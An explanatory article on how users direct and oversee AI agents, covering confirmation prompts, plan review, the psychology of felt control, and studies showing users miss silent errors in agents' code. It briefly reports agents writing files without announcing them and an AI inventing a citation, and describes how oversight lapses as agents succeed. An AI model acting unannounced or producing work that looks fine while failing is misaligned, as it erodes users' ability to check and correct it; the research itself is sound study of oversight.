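# How users experience and oversee actions that AI agents take on their behalf

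## What does it mean for an AI agent to act for you, and how can you oversee it?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions in other software for a user, rather than only answering. Asked about a weekend away, a chatbot lists places to stay, while an agent with the right access can open a booking site, fill in the dates, pay with the user's card and write to the property's owner. Computer-use agents do this through the same screens, buttons and forms a person would use, while other agents send commands directly to the software. Oversight is anything a user does to direct, check, stop or correct an agent, before, during or after it acts.

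Most agents run on the same loop, which Prakash (2026), in *Long-horizon agents and durable execution*, finds in coding agents such as Claude Code and personal assistants such as OpenClaw. Given a goal, a language model reads the situation (the request, the page on the screen, the result of the last command) and chooses an action. The software around the model carries out that action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses the next action. This continues until the model judges the goal met or something stops it.

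The user therefore sets a goal, and the model chooses most of the individual actions as it goes, based on what it finds, so nobody can list them all beforehand. The loop can also run for a long time. Prakash describes an agent that orders stock for a manufacturer. It collects quotes, waits two days for a manager to approve the price, places the order and then waits three weeks for the goods. If the supplier raises the price after the order is placed, the manager has approved a price that no longer applies.

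The amount of work an agent can do before anyone checks it has grown quickly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, uses a measure called the time horizon, which is the length of task a model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer and harder tasks, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months. The doubling time is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's figures and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, whereas a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

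OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures independence more directly. In October, the company's agents finished, without human intervention, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports a rise from 13% to 35%. These measures all cover software and research work, and they apply only loosely to errands such as booking a cottage, where success depends partly on what the user would have wanted.

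### What separates an action from an answer

An AI's answer changes nothing until the user acts on it, but an agent's action has already changed something by the time the user hears about it. For example, money may have left an account, or a stranger may have read a message.

*Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026) reports an experiment on this difference. Twenty computer science undergraduates at Virginia Tech used OpenClaw for five ordinary student tasks. OpenClaw is an agent that runs on the user's own machine and can edit files, browse the web and send messages. In one task, it compared three internship offers and recommended the best match. In another, it wrote an email to a professor and sent it. Students could ignore a recommendation they disliked, but they couldn't unsend the email.

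Two properties of the email matter here. Reversibility is whether the user can restore the earlier state afterwards, and external visibility is whether the action reaches anyone other than the user. Irreversible actions are often externally visible, but not always. Deleting the only copy of a private file is irreversible, but no one else sees it. A public comment can be deleted after a minute, though some people may have read it by then. Both properties are distinct from stakes, meaning how much harm an error would do. A routine email to a professor has modest stakes, but the user can't unsend it.

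These labels are more useful when applied to each action than to the whole errand. Pochampally and colleagues classed one task, checking which version of an assignment to submit, as high-stakes and irreversible. But the agent only named the right file and looked for missing materials. The student could still check the result before acting on it, so the output was closer to advice. The researchers acknowledge that this task and the email task differ in several ways, so their design cannot isolate the effect of any one difference.

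### Where the user can step in

Suppose a user asks an agent to book a cottage for a weekend in May, for no more than $600, and to email the host about arriving late. The agent might proceed as follows.

| What the agent does | Can the user undo it? | Does anyone else see it? | Where the user can step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draws up a plan | Yes | No | Standing rules, plan review |
| Searches the site and compares cottages | Nothing to undo | No other person | Watching, interrupting |
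| Saves a shortlist on the user's computer | Yes, if the user knows the file exists | No | Activity log, undo |
| Fills in the dates and card details | Yes, until it submits them | Not yet | Watching, taking over |
| Pays for the cottage | Depends on the cancellation terms | Yes | Confirmation prompt |
| Emails the host | No | Yes | Confirmation prompt, with the text in view |
| Reports that it has finished | Nothing to undo | No | Trace, activity log, undo |

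Cheng, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Design Space of User Experience for Computer Use Agents*, charted most of these points by reviewing nine existing agents and interviewing eight practitioners. They then ran sessions with 20 employees of a large technology company who already knew something about such agents. Each participant typed requests to an "agent" that was actually a researcher in another room, controlling the mouse on a vacation rental or shopping site. In some runs, the researcher deliberately got stuck in a loop or selected an option the participant had not asked for. Other runs led up to a purchase or to contact with another person. Such sessions are a good way to learn what people want from an agent, but they cannot establish which controls prevent mistakes, and the participants were not typical of the public.

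The earliest control is the standing rule, which the user sets in advance to allow a kind of action, forbid it, or require the agent to ask first. For the trip, the user might allow searches, require the agent to ask before any payment or email, and forbid it to open anything medical. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants wanted that last rule for a health app. Pochampally and colleagues suggest a scheme like the permissions on a phone, but they warn that users faced with too many settings may accept something far too loose or far too strict instead of working through the options. A rule also treats all emails to hosts the same, whether they are courteous or embarrassing.

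Plan review comes next. The agent lists the steps it will take, and the user corrects the list before anything happens. One participant in Cheng and colleagues' study valued this as "a way of checking that I was correctly understood". In the trip, a plan might put the payment before the question about late arrival. The user can reverse those steps before the agent pays a host who might refuse late arrivals. But the agent writes its plan before it has seen what the site offers, so it may have to depart from the plan. Participants wanted to know when that happened, and some saw little use for a plan on short, familiar tasks.

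Once the agent is running, a confirmation prompt lets the user allow or refuse a specific action before the agent takes it. Participants wanted a prompt just before anything irreversible. One described letting the agent log in and enter the payment method without interruption, then having it stop just before the final click. Another thought people would soon let an agent pay for a pizza but would hesitate over larger sums. A prompt that shows the email about to be sent also gives the user much more to judge than one that only reads "Send email to host?"

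The user can also watch the agent work, interrupt it, or take over for a few steps and then hand control back. Participants used the interrupt button mostly when the agent had made a mistake or got stuck, and they usually wanted to give it a new instruction straight away. With a confirmation prompt, the agent doesn't send the email until the user approves it, whereas with only an interrupt button, the agent sends the email unless the user stops it.

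After the run, the user can read the trace, which records the agent's steps, reasons and screenshots, and often a plainer activity log of files touched, messages sent and sums paid. A log is useful even for harmless actions. In Pochampally and colleagues' study, the agent wrote a schedule file into the students' folder without announcing it, and eight of the 20 remarked that this surprised them. Whether an action can be undone depends on the properties in the table. The user can delete the shortlist and perhaps cancel the cottage booking, but can only follow the email with a second one, which may repair the damage but does not take back the first. Showing all these controls on the screen does not guarantee that they stop unwanted actions, and only experiments can show whether they do.

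### Levels of automation

Engineers were asking how much to hand over to machines long before language models existed. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the idea of graded levels to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, refined the idea by separating four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying out the action. Each can range from fully manual to fully automatic. The traveller might leave the search and comparison entirely to the agent, pick the cottage personally, and let the agent fill in the forms. A single overall level would hide these differences. Parasuraman and colleagues also stress that automation changes what people do and does not merely replace it.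 For example, someone who hands over a booking now has to check it.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng and colleagues, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator directs the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it fails, reaches a risky point or needs permission, and an observer has activity logs and an emergency off switch. Cheng and colleagues' participants expected to move between reviewing and controlling the agent as the task required, and did not want to stay in any one role. For the trip, this could mean observing the search and approving the payment.

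### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

A claim that some form of oversight "works" can mean at least four different things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

Felt control is the user's sense of controlling what happens. Psychologists study it as the "sense of agency", and the most direct way to measure it is to ask people to rate it. Actual control is the degree to which the user's decisions change what the agent does. A questionnaire cannot measure this, so researchers have to observe behaviour, for instance by planting a wrong date in a booking and counting how many people stop the agent before it pays.

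Satisfaction is how pleased the user is with the agent and its work, and researchers usually ask about it as soon as the task ends. A single question is too crude to measure it. Pochampally and colleagues asked students separately about success, usefulness, trust and whether they wanted the agent to ask before acting, and found that people can think an email adequate and still object that the agent sent it without asking first.

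Later distress is the regret, worry or self-blame that may follow once the consequences become clear. The traveller who was content on Tuesday may feel differently in May, after finding that the cottage is an hour from the sea. To study this, researchers need to look at outcomes that matter to people and talk to those people again later. Pochampally and colleagues' sessions lasted about 45 minutes and used invented documents and a test email account, so their results cover immediate reactions but not how a student would feel a week after a real email had gone wrong.

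Users who watch an agent work on screen can feel more in control than they are. One of Cheng and colleagues' participants said that seeing the agent operate the page gives users "a perception that human still have control". Another said the interrupt button was "definitely not enough" unless the user stared at the agent the whole time, and participants generally doubted that they would watch in full detail in real life. In the trip example, a user might follow the cursor through the search and the forms, feel in charge, and turn to another window just before the agent sends the email. The user may well still feel in charge, but had no control over that action. Conversely, a standing rule that blocks every payment above $600 constrains the agent even while the user sleeps, but it may give the user no feeling of control.

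As agents do more work, people can watch less of it. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, report that by August, agents in interactive use at the company were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Its non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Anthropic makes these agents and is an extreme case.

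## Do people feel in control of what software does for them?

A traveller who gets an agent to book a cottage for May by typing one sentence has caused the booking without carrying out any of its steps. If the booking still feels like the traveller's own doing, the traveller has a sense of agency over it. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) defines the sense of agency as the experience of controlling both one's body and the external environment.

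People can feel more or less in control than they are. At a Ouija board, they push the pointer but feel that they have little to do with its movement. Gamblers bet more when they start the gamble themselves than when someone else does, although the odds are the same. *I did that! Measuring Users’ Experience of Agency in their own Actions* (Coyle, Moore and colleagues, 2012) gives both examples to show how easily the feeling of control shifts.

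Psychologists also distinguish between the feeling and the judgement of agency. The feeling is a faint background sense, while acting, that the action is one's own, and the judgement is the answer a person gives when asked who did it. Researchers measure the two in different ways, and the results often differ.

### Ratings and intentional binding

Ratings, for instance on a slider from "No Control" to "Full Control", capture the judgement of agency, which is what a designer of agents wants to know about. But people barely notice the feeling of agency while they act. *What Is the Sense of Agency and Why Does it Matter?* describes it as "phenomenologically thin", so people asked to rate it may simply report who did what.

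In 2002, Patrick Haggard and colleagues introduced a measure that doesn't require asking people about control. When people press a button and the press causes a beep, they tend to judge the press as later than it was and the beep as earlier, so the interval seems shorter. When magnetic stimulation of the brain triggered the movement, the interval seemed longer instead. The shortening is called intentional binding, and many researchers treat more of it as a sign of a stronger sense of agency.

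Coyle and colleagues' first experiment shows how researchers calculate a binding score. Eighteen people watched a small clock whose hand went round once every 2,560 milliseconds, and reported where the hand was when they pressed a button or heard a beep. When a press caused a beep, the beep always came 250 milliseconds later. The researchers averaged the errors in these reports over many trials.

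| What the person timed | Average error (judged time minus actual time) |
|---|---|
| A press that caused no beep | −4.10 ms |
| A press that caused a beep | +2.71 ms |
| A beep that the computer played by itself | +16.46 ms |
| A beep that the person's press caused | −19.64 ms |

People judged the press 2.71 − (−4.10) = 6.81 milliseconds later when it caused a beep than when it had no effect. They judged the beep 16.46 − (−19.64) = 36.10 milliseconds earlier when they had caused it than when it occurred alone. The binding score is the sum, about 43 milliseconds. If people had made the same errors as they did for isolated events, the judged interval between press and beep would have been 250 + 4.10 + 16.46, or about 271 milliseconds, but it was about 228.

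When the same people tapped their own forearm instead of a button, the score rose to 109 milliseconds, which Coyle and colleagues interpreted as a stronger sense of agency. But scores vary widely between people. The standard deviation for the button was 67 milliseconds, larger than the average, so one person's score provides very little information.

Many later studies simply ask people how long the interval lasted. This method can't show whether the perceived time of the press or of the beep has shifted, but it suits tasks in which people need to look at something other than a clock.

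### Does binding measure agency at all?

Someone who presses a button to make a beep has both an intention and an obvious cause to connect with the sound, while someone who only hears a beep has neither. *Intentional binding without intentional action* (2019), a NeuroBanter blog post, explains that people may perceive any two events as closer together in time if the events seem to share a cause, and that intention may play no part. The post comes from a team that tested this possibility.

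*Intentional Binding Without Intentional Action* used virtual reality to match what people saw and heard with and without an action of their own. Binding, the perceived shortening of the interval between an action and its result, was just as strong when participants only watched a virtual copy of their own arm press the button as when they pressed it themselves. *Evaluating the Bayesian causal inference model of intentional binding through computational modeling* describes an older result consistent with this one. The perceived interval stopped shrinking once experimenters led people to believe that the first event hadn't caused the second.

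The dispute is still open. Wiesing and Zimmermann (2024), in *Intentional binding*, reran the virtual reality experiment, and Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner Enhances Implicit and Reduces Explicit Sense of Agency*, cite their findings as contrary evidence. *No evidence in favor of the existence of “intentional” binding* (2024) supports the sceptics, arguing that earlier experiments mixed intention with other possible causes of the effect. Le and colleagues accept that binding has limits but think it can still indicate agency if researchers compare each condition with a closely matched one in which nobody acts.

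A more practical problem with using binding to evaluate software is that it may not measure the same thing as ratings. If it did, people who score high on one should tend to score high on the other. *Do Implicit and Explicit Measures of the Sense of Agency Measure the Same Thing?* (Dewey and Knoblich, 2014) found no such correlation. *Temporal binding and sense of agency in major depression* also found none, in patients or in the comparison group.

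*Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) reports an even larger gap between the two measures. Forty-six students each held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. They worked alone, shared the cursor with another student, or shared it with a computer that picked a button at random and dragged their hand towards it. Afterwards they rated whether they had felt they were pressing the button intentionally, on a scale from −3 to +3. The average rating was +2.57 for working alone, +0.24 for the human partner and −2.24 for the computer. Yet their average judgements of the interval between the press and the tone that followed did not differ reliably between the three conditions. Such interval judgements are therefore a poor guide to whether a user feels in charge of an agent.

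In that experiment, students with a human partner who reported more agency did show more binding, and they tended to lead the movement. Woolford and Suzuki think binding reflects how well people can predict the movement and its effect. For delegated work, agency ratings are better evidence of felt control, and binding at most indicates how closely people connect an action with its result.

### When the agent does exactly what was wanted

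The two main theories of the sense of agency disagree about what a perfect piece of delegated work should feel like.

On the first theory, the feeling comes from the system that controls movement. As the brain sends a command to the muscles, it predicts what the movement will look, sound and feel like, and compares the prediction with what happens. If they match, the person feels "I did that". A traveller who presses Enter can predict that the key will go down and the request will appear on the screen. But the traveller's brain sends no command to the muscles for the agent's clicks on the booking site, so it has no such prediction to compare them with. On this theory, the booking shouldn't feel like the traveller's own action, however well the agent does it.

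The rival theory, associated with the psychologist Daniel Wegner, holds that people infer after the fact that they caused an outcome because they had intended it. *Action and perception in social contexts* describes a test by Wegner and Wheatley in which two people moved a computer mouse together and either could stop it. Participants reported a high degree of agency over stops the other person had made when they had heard the name of the object just before the cursor stopped on it.

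On this theory, a traveller should feel partly responsible for a booking when the agent chooses the cottage they had in mind, and less responsible when it chooses an equally good one they had never pictured. This feeling should also weaken when the traveller can see another cause, such as the agent's cursor filling in the form.

Limerick and colleagues think the brain combines signals from the body with evidence from the situation, giving more weight to whichever is more reliable. Someone who delegates a booking gets almost no relevant signals from the body, so their feeling of control should depend mainly on whether the result fits the request and on who they believe did it. Beliefs can weaken this feeling even for people's own actions. In one experiment they review, people showed less binding for effects they had caused themselves if they believed someone else had caused them.

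Another study in their review found that when people controlled the goal, how much they controlled the detailed movements no longer affected their sense of agency. If that holds for AI agents, a user who decides what the agent should achieve could let it do all the clicking and still feel in control. But these experiments involved cursors and tones, and the person's goal was simple enough to state completely. A user who asks an agent for "somewhere nice near the sea" leaves it to decide much of the goal.

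### Autopilots and helpful cursors

What happens to felt control as a machine takes over more of a task? Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, put 13 people from the French aerospace laboratory in front of a flight simulator. None had any particular expertise in flying. When another aircraft appeared on their path, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. The researchers divided these jobs in four ways:

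- The participant did all three.
- The computer chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
- The computer chose and set the heading, and the participant only pressed the button.
- The computer did everything while the participant watched.

A message appeared 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds after the command and reported whether the aircraft had avoided the conflict. Participants estimated this delay. After each block of nine trials, they also rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre.

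Ratings fell with every step towards full automation, and estimates of the delay grew longer, which means less binding. The third arrangement is the closest to a confirmation prompt, since the machine prepares everything and waits for a press. People felt more involved in it than when they only watched, but less than when they had set the heading or chosen it themselves. So approving an action can preserve some feeling of control, but not as much as making the decision.

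Berberian and colleagues also report that binding and ratings were closely related, with an average correlation of −0.84 between delay estimates and ratings. This is weaker support for binding than it looks, because each person's correlation came from only four points, one per level of automation, and both measures changed steadily from level to level. Two quite different reactions to automation would have produced a similar correlation. At the shortest delay, automation had no significant effect on the estimates. The researchers suggest that binding occurs within a window of time that depends on the task.

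In their second experiment, Coyle and colleagues tested a gentler form of help. Twenty-four people used a mouse to hit whichever of two targets they preferred, while software pulled the cursor towards the nearest one. The pull was absent, mild, medium or high. At the high setting, the cursor kept moving to the target even if the person stopped moving the mouse. Each hit caused a beep after a short delay, and participants estimated how long the delay was.

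People underestimated the delay by about 17 milliseconds with no help and 16 with mild help, but overestimated it by 10 with medium help and 5 with high help. Participants' comments suggested that they had noticed even the mild pull. Coyle and colleagues had expected the sense of agency to fall gradually as help increased. They conclude that a computer can help up to a "tipping point" without any loss in the sense of agency, which drops beyond that point.

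One small experiment can't establish where such a point lies, or even that it exists. The difference between mild and medium help was statistically significant, but the overall test only just reached the usual threshold (p = 0.05). The experiment also measured control only through binding, and nobody rated their control or said how much help they would accept. The software was designed so that it would almost never mistake the person's target, whereas an agent may book the wrong weekend. Coyle and colleagues left the effect of such mistakes to later work.

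### A partner that might act

Using an agent often means sharing a task with it. If a user lets an agent answer routine email, for example, either of them may reply to a given message. Le and colleagues studied a simplified version of this situation, in which a person keeps the same power to act but a partner can act too.

Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but if the circle turned red, they lost the maximum. In some blocks they worked with "Bobby", a smiling emoji programmed to act on 30% of trials, and only once the circle was above 80% of its full size. After each trial, participants held down the space bar to reproduce the interval between a tone and the circle's change of colour, then rated their control from 1 to 100. The researchers analysed only trials on which the participant had acted. A second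 experiment added blocks in which Bobby was present but could not act.

| | Experiment 1 (123 people) | Experiment 2 (102 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Control rating, alone | 68.7 | 71.6 |
| Control rating, Bobby only watching | not tested | 69.7 |
| Control rating, Bobby able to act | 63.5 | 62.0 |
| Judged interval as a share of the real one, alone | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Judged interval, Bobby only watching | not tested | 0.87 |
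| Judged interval, Bobby able to act | 0.91 | 0.84 |

People felt less in control when Bobby, an agent, could act, even though Bobby didn't limit what they could do. Bobby's presence alone made no reliable difference. The evidence for the drop in felt control is strong, but the drop is modest. It suggests that just giving an agent permission to act may reduce how much control people feel over what they still do themselves. People also stopped the circle less often when Bobby could help, on 66 to 68% of trials compared with about 82% when they were alone.

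Binding moved in the opposite direction from the ratings. People judged the interval between action and effect to be shorter when Bobby could act, as if they felt more agency. Le and colleagues suggest that acting is more of a choice when people could have left it to a partner, and that this choice strengthens the link between action and effect. They attribute the lower ratings to diffusion of responsibility, since people have to consider what the partner might do and then credit themselves with less of the outcome. Whether people also feel less responsible for harm is a separate question.

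The evidence that binding increased is much weaker. Le and colleagues measured its strength with a Bayes factor, which is how many times better the data fit a real difference than no difference. The factor for binding was only 2.3 in the first experiment. Combining both experiments gave about 3 for binding, compared with over 1,000 for the control ratings. In the second experiment, binding also did not differ reliably between the blocks in which Bobby could act and those in which Bobby only watched.

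How much control people feel may also depend on the kind of partner they have. In an earlier experiment by Ciardo and colleagues, described by Le and colleagues, people had to stop a balloon inflating before it burst. They felt less control when a robot could also stop it, but a mechanical pump had no such effect. Ciardo and colleagues thought this was because the robot seemed to act with intentions. Software that chats and explains its plans may seem more like the robot than the pump, though Le and colleagues found no link between how much control participants reported and their general tendency to see human qualities in machines.

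### Feeling agency over someone else's action

Some researchers argue that people can feel "vicarious agency", a sense of agency over actions they did not perform at all. If users felt this over their agents' actions, they might lose little of their sense of control when they delegate.

*Minimal conditions for the emergence of a vicarious sense of agency toward artificial agents* reports two experiments. In one, participants pressed a key to produce a tone. In the other, the computer generated the keypress while they did nothing. Binding appeared in both, but in the second it depended on participants being able to perceive both the keypress's immediate effect and the later tone. Recordings of brain activity suggested that the two cases involve different processes, and that predicting one's own movements plays a part only when people press the key themselves.

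Other results are mixed. *Human-likeness and attribution of intentionality predict vicarious sense of agency over humanoid robot actions* had people press keys as a robot instructed. People who thought the robot was more human-like showed more binding, although binding was stronger when people chose the keys freely. *Social Transmission of Experience of Agency* found no significant difference between watching a human and watching a non-human agent, but it cites an earlier study in which people judged the timing of another person's actions as they judged their own, and judged a machine's differently.

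Most of this evidence relies on binding, and researchers dispute what binding measures. If people perceive any cause and its effect as closer together in time, they should show binding for a computer's keypress whether or not they feel they had a part in it. When Woolford and Suzuki asked people directly, nearly all denied having intentionally pressed the button with the computer. But that computer did not act on what they wanted. A fairer test for agents would use a machine that carries out the user's choice, and would ask for ratings as well as measuring binding.

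### From a button press to an hour of work

In these experiments, people performed or watched one small action, saw its result within about three seconds, and repeated this dozens of times. Someone who delegates an hour of work gives one instruction, and the agent then makes many decisions that the person may never see. The result arrives much later, may be partly right, and may matter to other people. Binding can't measure how in control that person feels, because a shift of 43 milliseconds is detectable in an interval of 250 milliseconds, but there is no sensible way to look for it in an hour. Limerick and colleagues warn that the measure may not suit interactions that take much longer.

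Researchers do not yet have a good objective measure of how much control people feel when technology assists them with mental tasks. *Whose mind is it anyway?* (Villa, Barth and colleagues, 2025) screened 434 papers on technologies that assist human abilities and found 27 that dealt with agency in mental tasks, with a general lack of objective measures. It proposes using brain recordings. In data from 27 people playing a risky card game, brain activity changed when the players believed an AI was assisting them, but this change could reflect attention or effort as much as a loss of control.

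Ratings and interviews can also be used to study longer work, as Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) did in *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets*. They built Pista, an agent that works inside Microsoft Excel and pauses whenever it changes data or makes a choice that affects later steps. At each pause, it shows the formula, the cells involved and a short explanation. The user can ask a question or correct just that step. If the correction affects later steps, Pista redoes them in a separate branch and keeps the original, so the user can compare the two.

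Sixteen people, most of them graduate students and the rest financial analysts, did one task with Pista and another with a version that had none of these features. The plain version changed the spreadsheet directly, then summarised its changes. Each task took up to 15 minutes and had five requirements, such as looking up prices across sheets or removing duplicate entries. Even in this study, then, delegated work took up at most half of the hour-long session.

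Participants rated their control higher with Pista, and 12 of the 16 said it made them feel more ownership of the result. They also understood the work better. Their explanations of what the agent had done and why contained an average of 4.4 relevant points with Pista and 2.9 without it. One participant described the plain version as a "black box model" that was "doing whatever it wants".

Some of the users' comments fit the inference theory well. One person approved Pista's steps "because it matched with what I wanted to do", and others said the steps resembled how they would have done the task themselves. Pista did the spreadsheet work, but users could compare each step with their own intentions before it continued. Berberian and colleagues' participants also felt more involved when they took part in the decision before the final button press.

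The study can't show which feature made participants feel more in control, because the plain version lacked all of them. Nearly everyone used the branches, but only six of the 16 participants used the display of formulas. Participants could also easily tell which version the researchers had designed to give them more control, and this may have influenced their answers. Adding controls doesn't always make people feel more in control. In another experiment, people gave equal control ratings to three different permission designs.

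Participants felt more in control with Pista, but their spreadsheets were not clearly better. The spreadsheets met 53% of the requirements with Pista and 50% with the plain version. With so few people and such varied results, the study could have missed a moderate difference in either direction. Still, most participants felt more ownership of work that, on average, failed to meet almost half of its requirements. That feeling may even have made some of them less careful. One participant trusted Pista more because they could inspect its reasoning, so they "didn't feel the need to be as thorough" when checking it.

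## Why do people stop checking an agent's work?

Decades ago, psychologists studied careless checking among people who supervised automated industrial plants and aircraft. Their explanations fit much of what happens with AI agents, although someone waiting for an agent to book a cottage is in a different position from a control-room operator.

### The ironies of automation

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, considered plants in which a computer ran the process while a person watched, ready to take over if something went wrong. Designers brought in the computer partly because they thought people were unreliable, yet they left people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, which often meant dealing with the unexpected. Bainbridge argued that automation, ironically, takes away what people need to do that job well.

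People's attention fails first. Experiments on vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators also monitor a machine poorly once it has worked acceptably for a long time. A classic remedy was to make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

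People also lose skills they stop using. An experienced operator adjusts a process in a few smooth moves, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct. Someone who used to run the plant by hand but now only monitors it may become as unskilled as a beginner, and an emergency requires more skill than usual. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of the time relied on skills that operators had gained from manual control and that their successors would never acquire.

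Operators also need to know what the process is doing right now. Those who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before taking over to get a feel for it. An operator who only monitors the process and suddenly has to step in must act on very little information.

Finally, companies install a computer because it makes certain decisions better than a person can, and then ask a person to judge whether it is making them well. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The person can't follow every decision as it happens and can only judge whether the results seem acceptable. People who ask an agent for a program they couldn't have written have the same problem.

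Later researchers named two parts of this account. Complacency, which Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh studied in 1993, is the reduced monitoring of a system that has proved reliable. The out-of-the-loop problem, which Endsley and Kiris described in 1995, is that people who leave a task to automation understand its state less well and find it harder to step in. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) applies both ideas to AI agents.

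Users can often leave an agent's finished work until they have time to read it, whereas a chemical process or an aircraft keeps moving while its operator catches up. The harder part for users is having a reason to read the work.

### How success leads to disengagement

Disengagement is a drop in how closely a user evaluates an agent's work, whether deliberate or unnoticed. The older research suggests that it begins with success, which lowers the expected value of a check. A check is worth making when

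p × d × L > c

where p is the user's estimate of the chance that the work contains a mistake, d is the chance that the check would reveal it, L is the loss this would prevent, and c is the cost of checking.

Suppose a traveller needs a few minutes, worth $2, to read through a booking before the agent pays. A mistake would cost $100, and the traveller would catch half of all mistakes by reading. If the traveller expects one booking in ten to be wrong, the check saves 0.1 × 0.5 × $100 = $5 on average. After a long run of good bookings, the traveller may expect only one in a hundred to be wrong. The check then saves 50 cents on average, which is less than the $2 of time it takes, so it makes sense to skip it.

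The traveller now turns to other things while the agent works, and soon no longer knows which sites it searched or what it assumed about the dates. Checking a booking means reconstructing all of this, so it takes more work and reveals fewer mistakes. Suppose a check costs $6 and reveals only a fifth of mistakes. Even if the traveller once again expects one booking in ten to be wrong, the check would save only $2 on average, so it isn't worth making.

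Each of these choices looks reasonable, but they all depend on p, which the traveller estimates from the mistakes they know about. A silent error, which no failed test, warning or visible fault reveals, doesn't change that estimate, so the agent's record looks better the less people check.

### What users notice about their own checking

Dissanayake and colleagues first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, eight of them students, about times when they had accepted its work without looking closely. Several said they paid less attention when the AI was doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked, and a third didn't look at much of what the agent was doing "unless it is not working".

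Some people deliberately checked less when little was at stake, when they were in a hurry or when the task didn't interest them. One insisted that the problem was discipline, not awareness: "I know I am doing it." But another said that when very busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it mindlessly". Several noticed only after something went wrong, in one case a citation to an article that didn't exist.

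Staying busy did not guarantee careful evaluation. One participant pointed out that a long exchange with an agent can still be mindless if the user mostly replies "yes", "no" or "this did not work, fix this". Similarly, Bainbridge's operators wrote down numbers without noticing them.

The interviewer described this kind of reduced checking to participants before asking whether they recognised it, so the interviews can't show how common it is. But they suggest that the same person can disengage on purpose in one situation and without noticing in another.

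### An experiment with silent errors

The researchers then tested whether people catch an agent's mistakes. Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each supervised a coding agent on six short tasks, such as calculating members' bills or removing duplicate names from a waiting list. The agent wrote its code directly into the file, and participants could read and edit it, run it on their own examples and ask the agent questions.

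They also had to make sure the code passed a set of automatic tests before handing it over. The instructions warned that these tests covered only basic functions and didn't guarantee that the code met every requirement. The agent's code was correct in two of the six tasks. In two others, it passed the tests but contained a silent error. In the last two, it failed the tests, and a comment explained the problem.

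Participants caught and fixed 28 (39%) of the 71 silent errors for which the researchers had results. A breakdown of all 71 cases shows that few of the misses happened because participants did nothing.

| How far the participant got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required tests | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for instance by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
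| Produced evidence of the error but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the error but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the error | 28 |

In the billing task, for example, the agent's code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not expose this error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would expose it, because the balance should then be zero. To think of this test, participants had to ask how the code might be wrong. Many instead relied on the evidence they already had. One ran the supplied tests and reported that "when both passed, I assumed the solution was correct".

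Nine of 12 people caught the billing error, but only one of 12 caught an error that merged back-to-back classes into a single booking. Because detection varied so much across the six errors, the 39% doesn't show how often people catch silent errors in general. People with more programming skill caught more silent errors (17% for beginners, 39% for intermediate programmers and 57% for advanced ones), although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

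### Confidence, thoroughness and time

After each task, participants rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements on a five-point scale. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed an error (79%), they chose 4 or 5. In the first round of three tasks, their average confidence was only slightly higher when they caught the error (4.30) than when they missed it (4.12). So people's confidence is a poor guide to whether they have overlooked something.

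Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more useful, averaging 4.14 for caught errors and 3.49 for missed ones. Of the sixteen people who caught one silent error and missed the other, ten said they had been more thorough on the one they caught. People could apparently tell when they had checked less than usual, but this didn't make them much less sure of the result.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they caught the silent error and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. The longer time includes fixing the error, so the difference doesn't show that five more minutes would have revealed the missed errors. Participants who caught errors also spent a larger share of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Measuring attention by clicks and keystrokes could therefore make the most careful users look idle.

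After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how their code had performed. Participants had caught 10 of 36 silent errors before this feedback, and they caught 18 of 35 after it. They didn't make extra checks in more tasks than before, but they recognised errors more often. One said that failing a task they thought they had done well suggested "there might be a trap in the questions". Practice may explain part of the improvement. Outside a laboratory, few people are told which silent errors they have missed.

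### How long does a visible failure keep people alert?

If success makes people careless, a visible failure should make them careful again. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent errors (50%) that came straight after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 (9%) when the agent did one task correctly in between.

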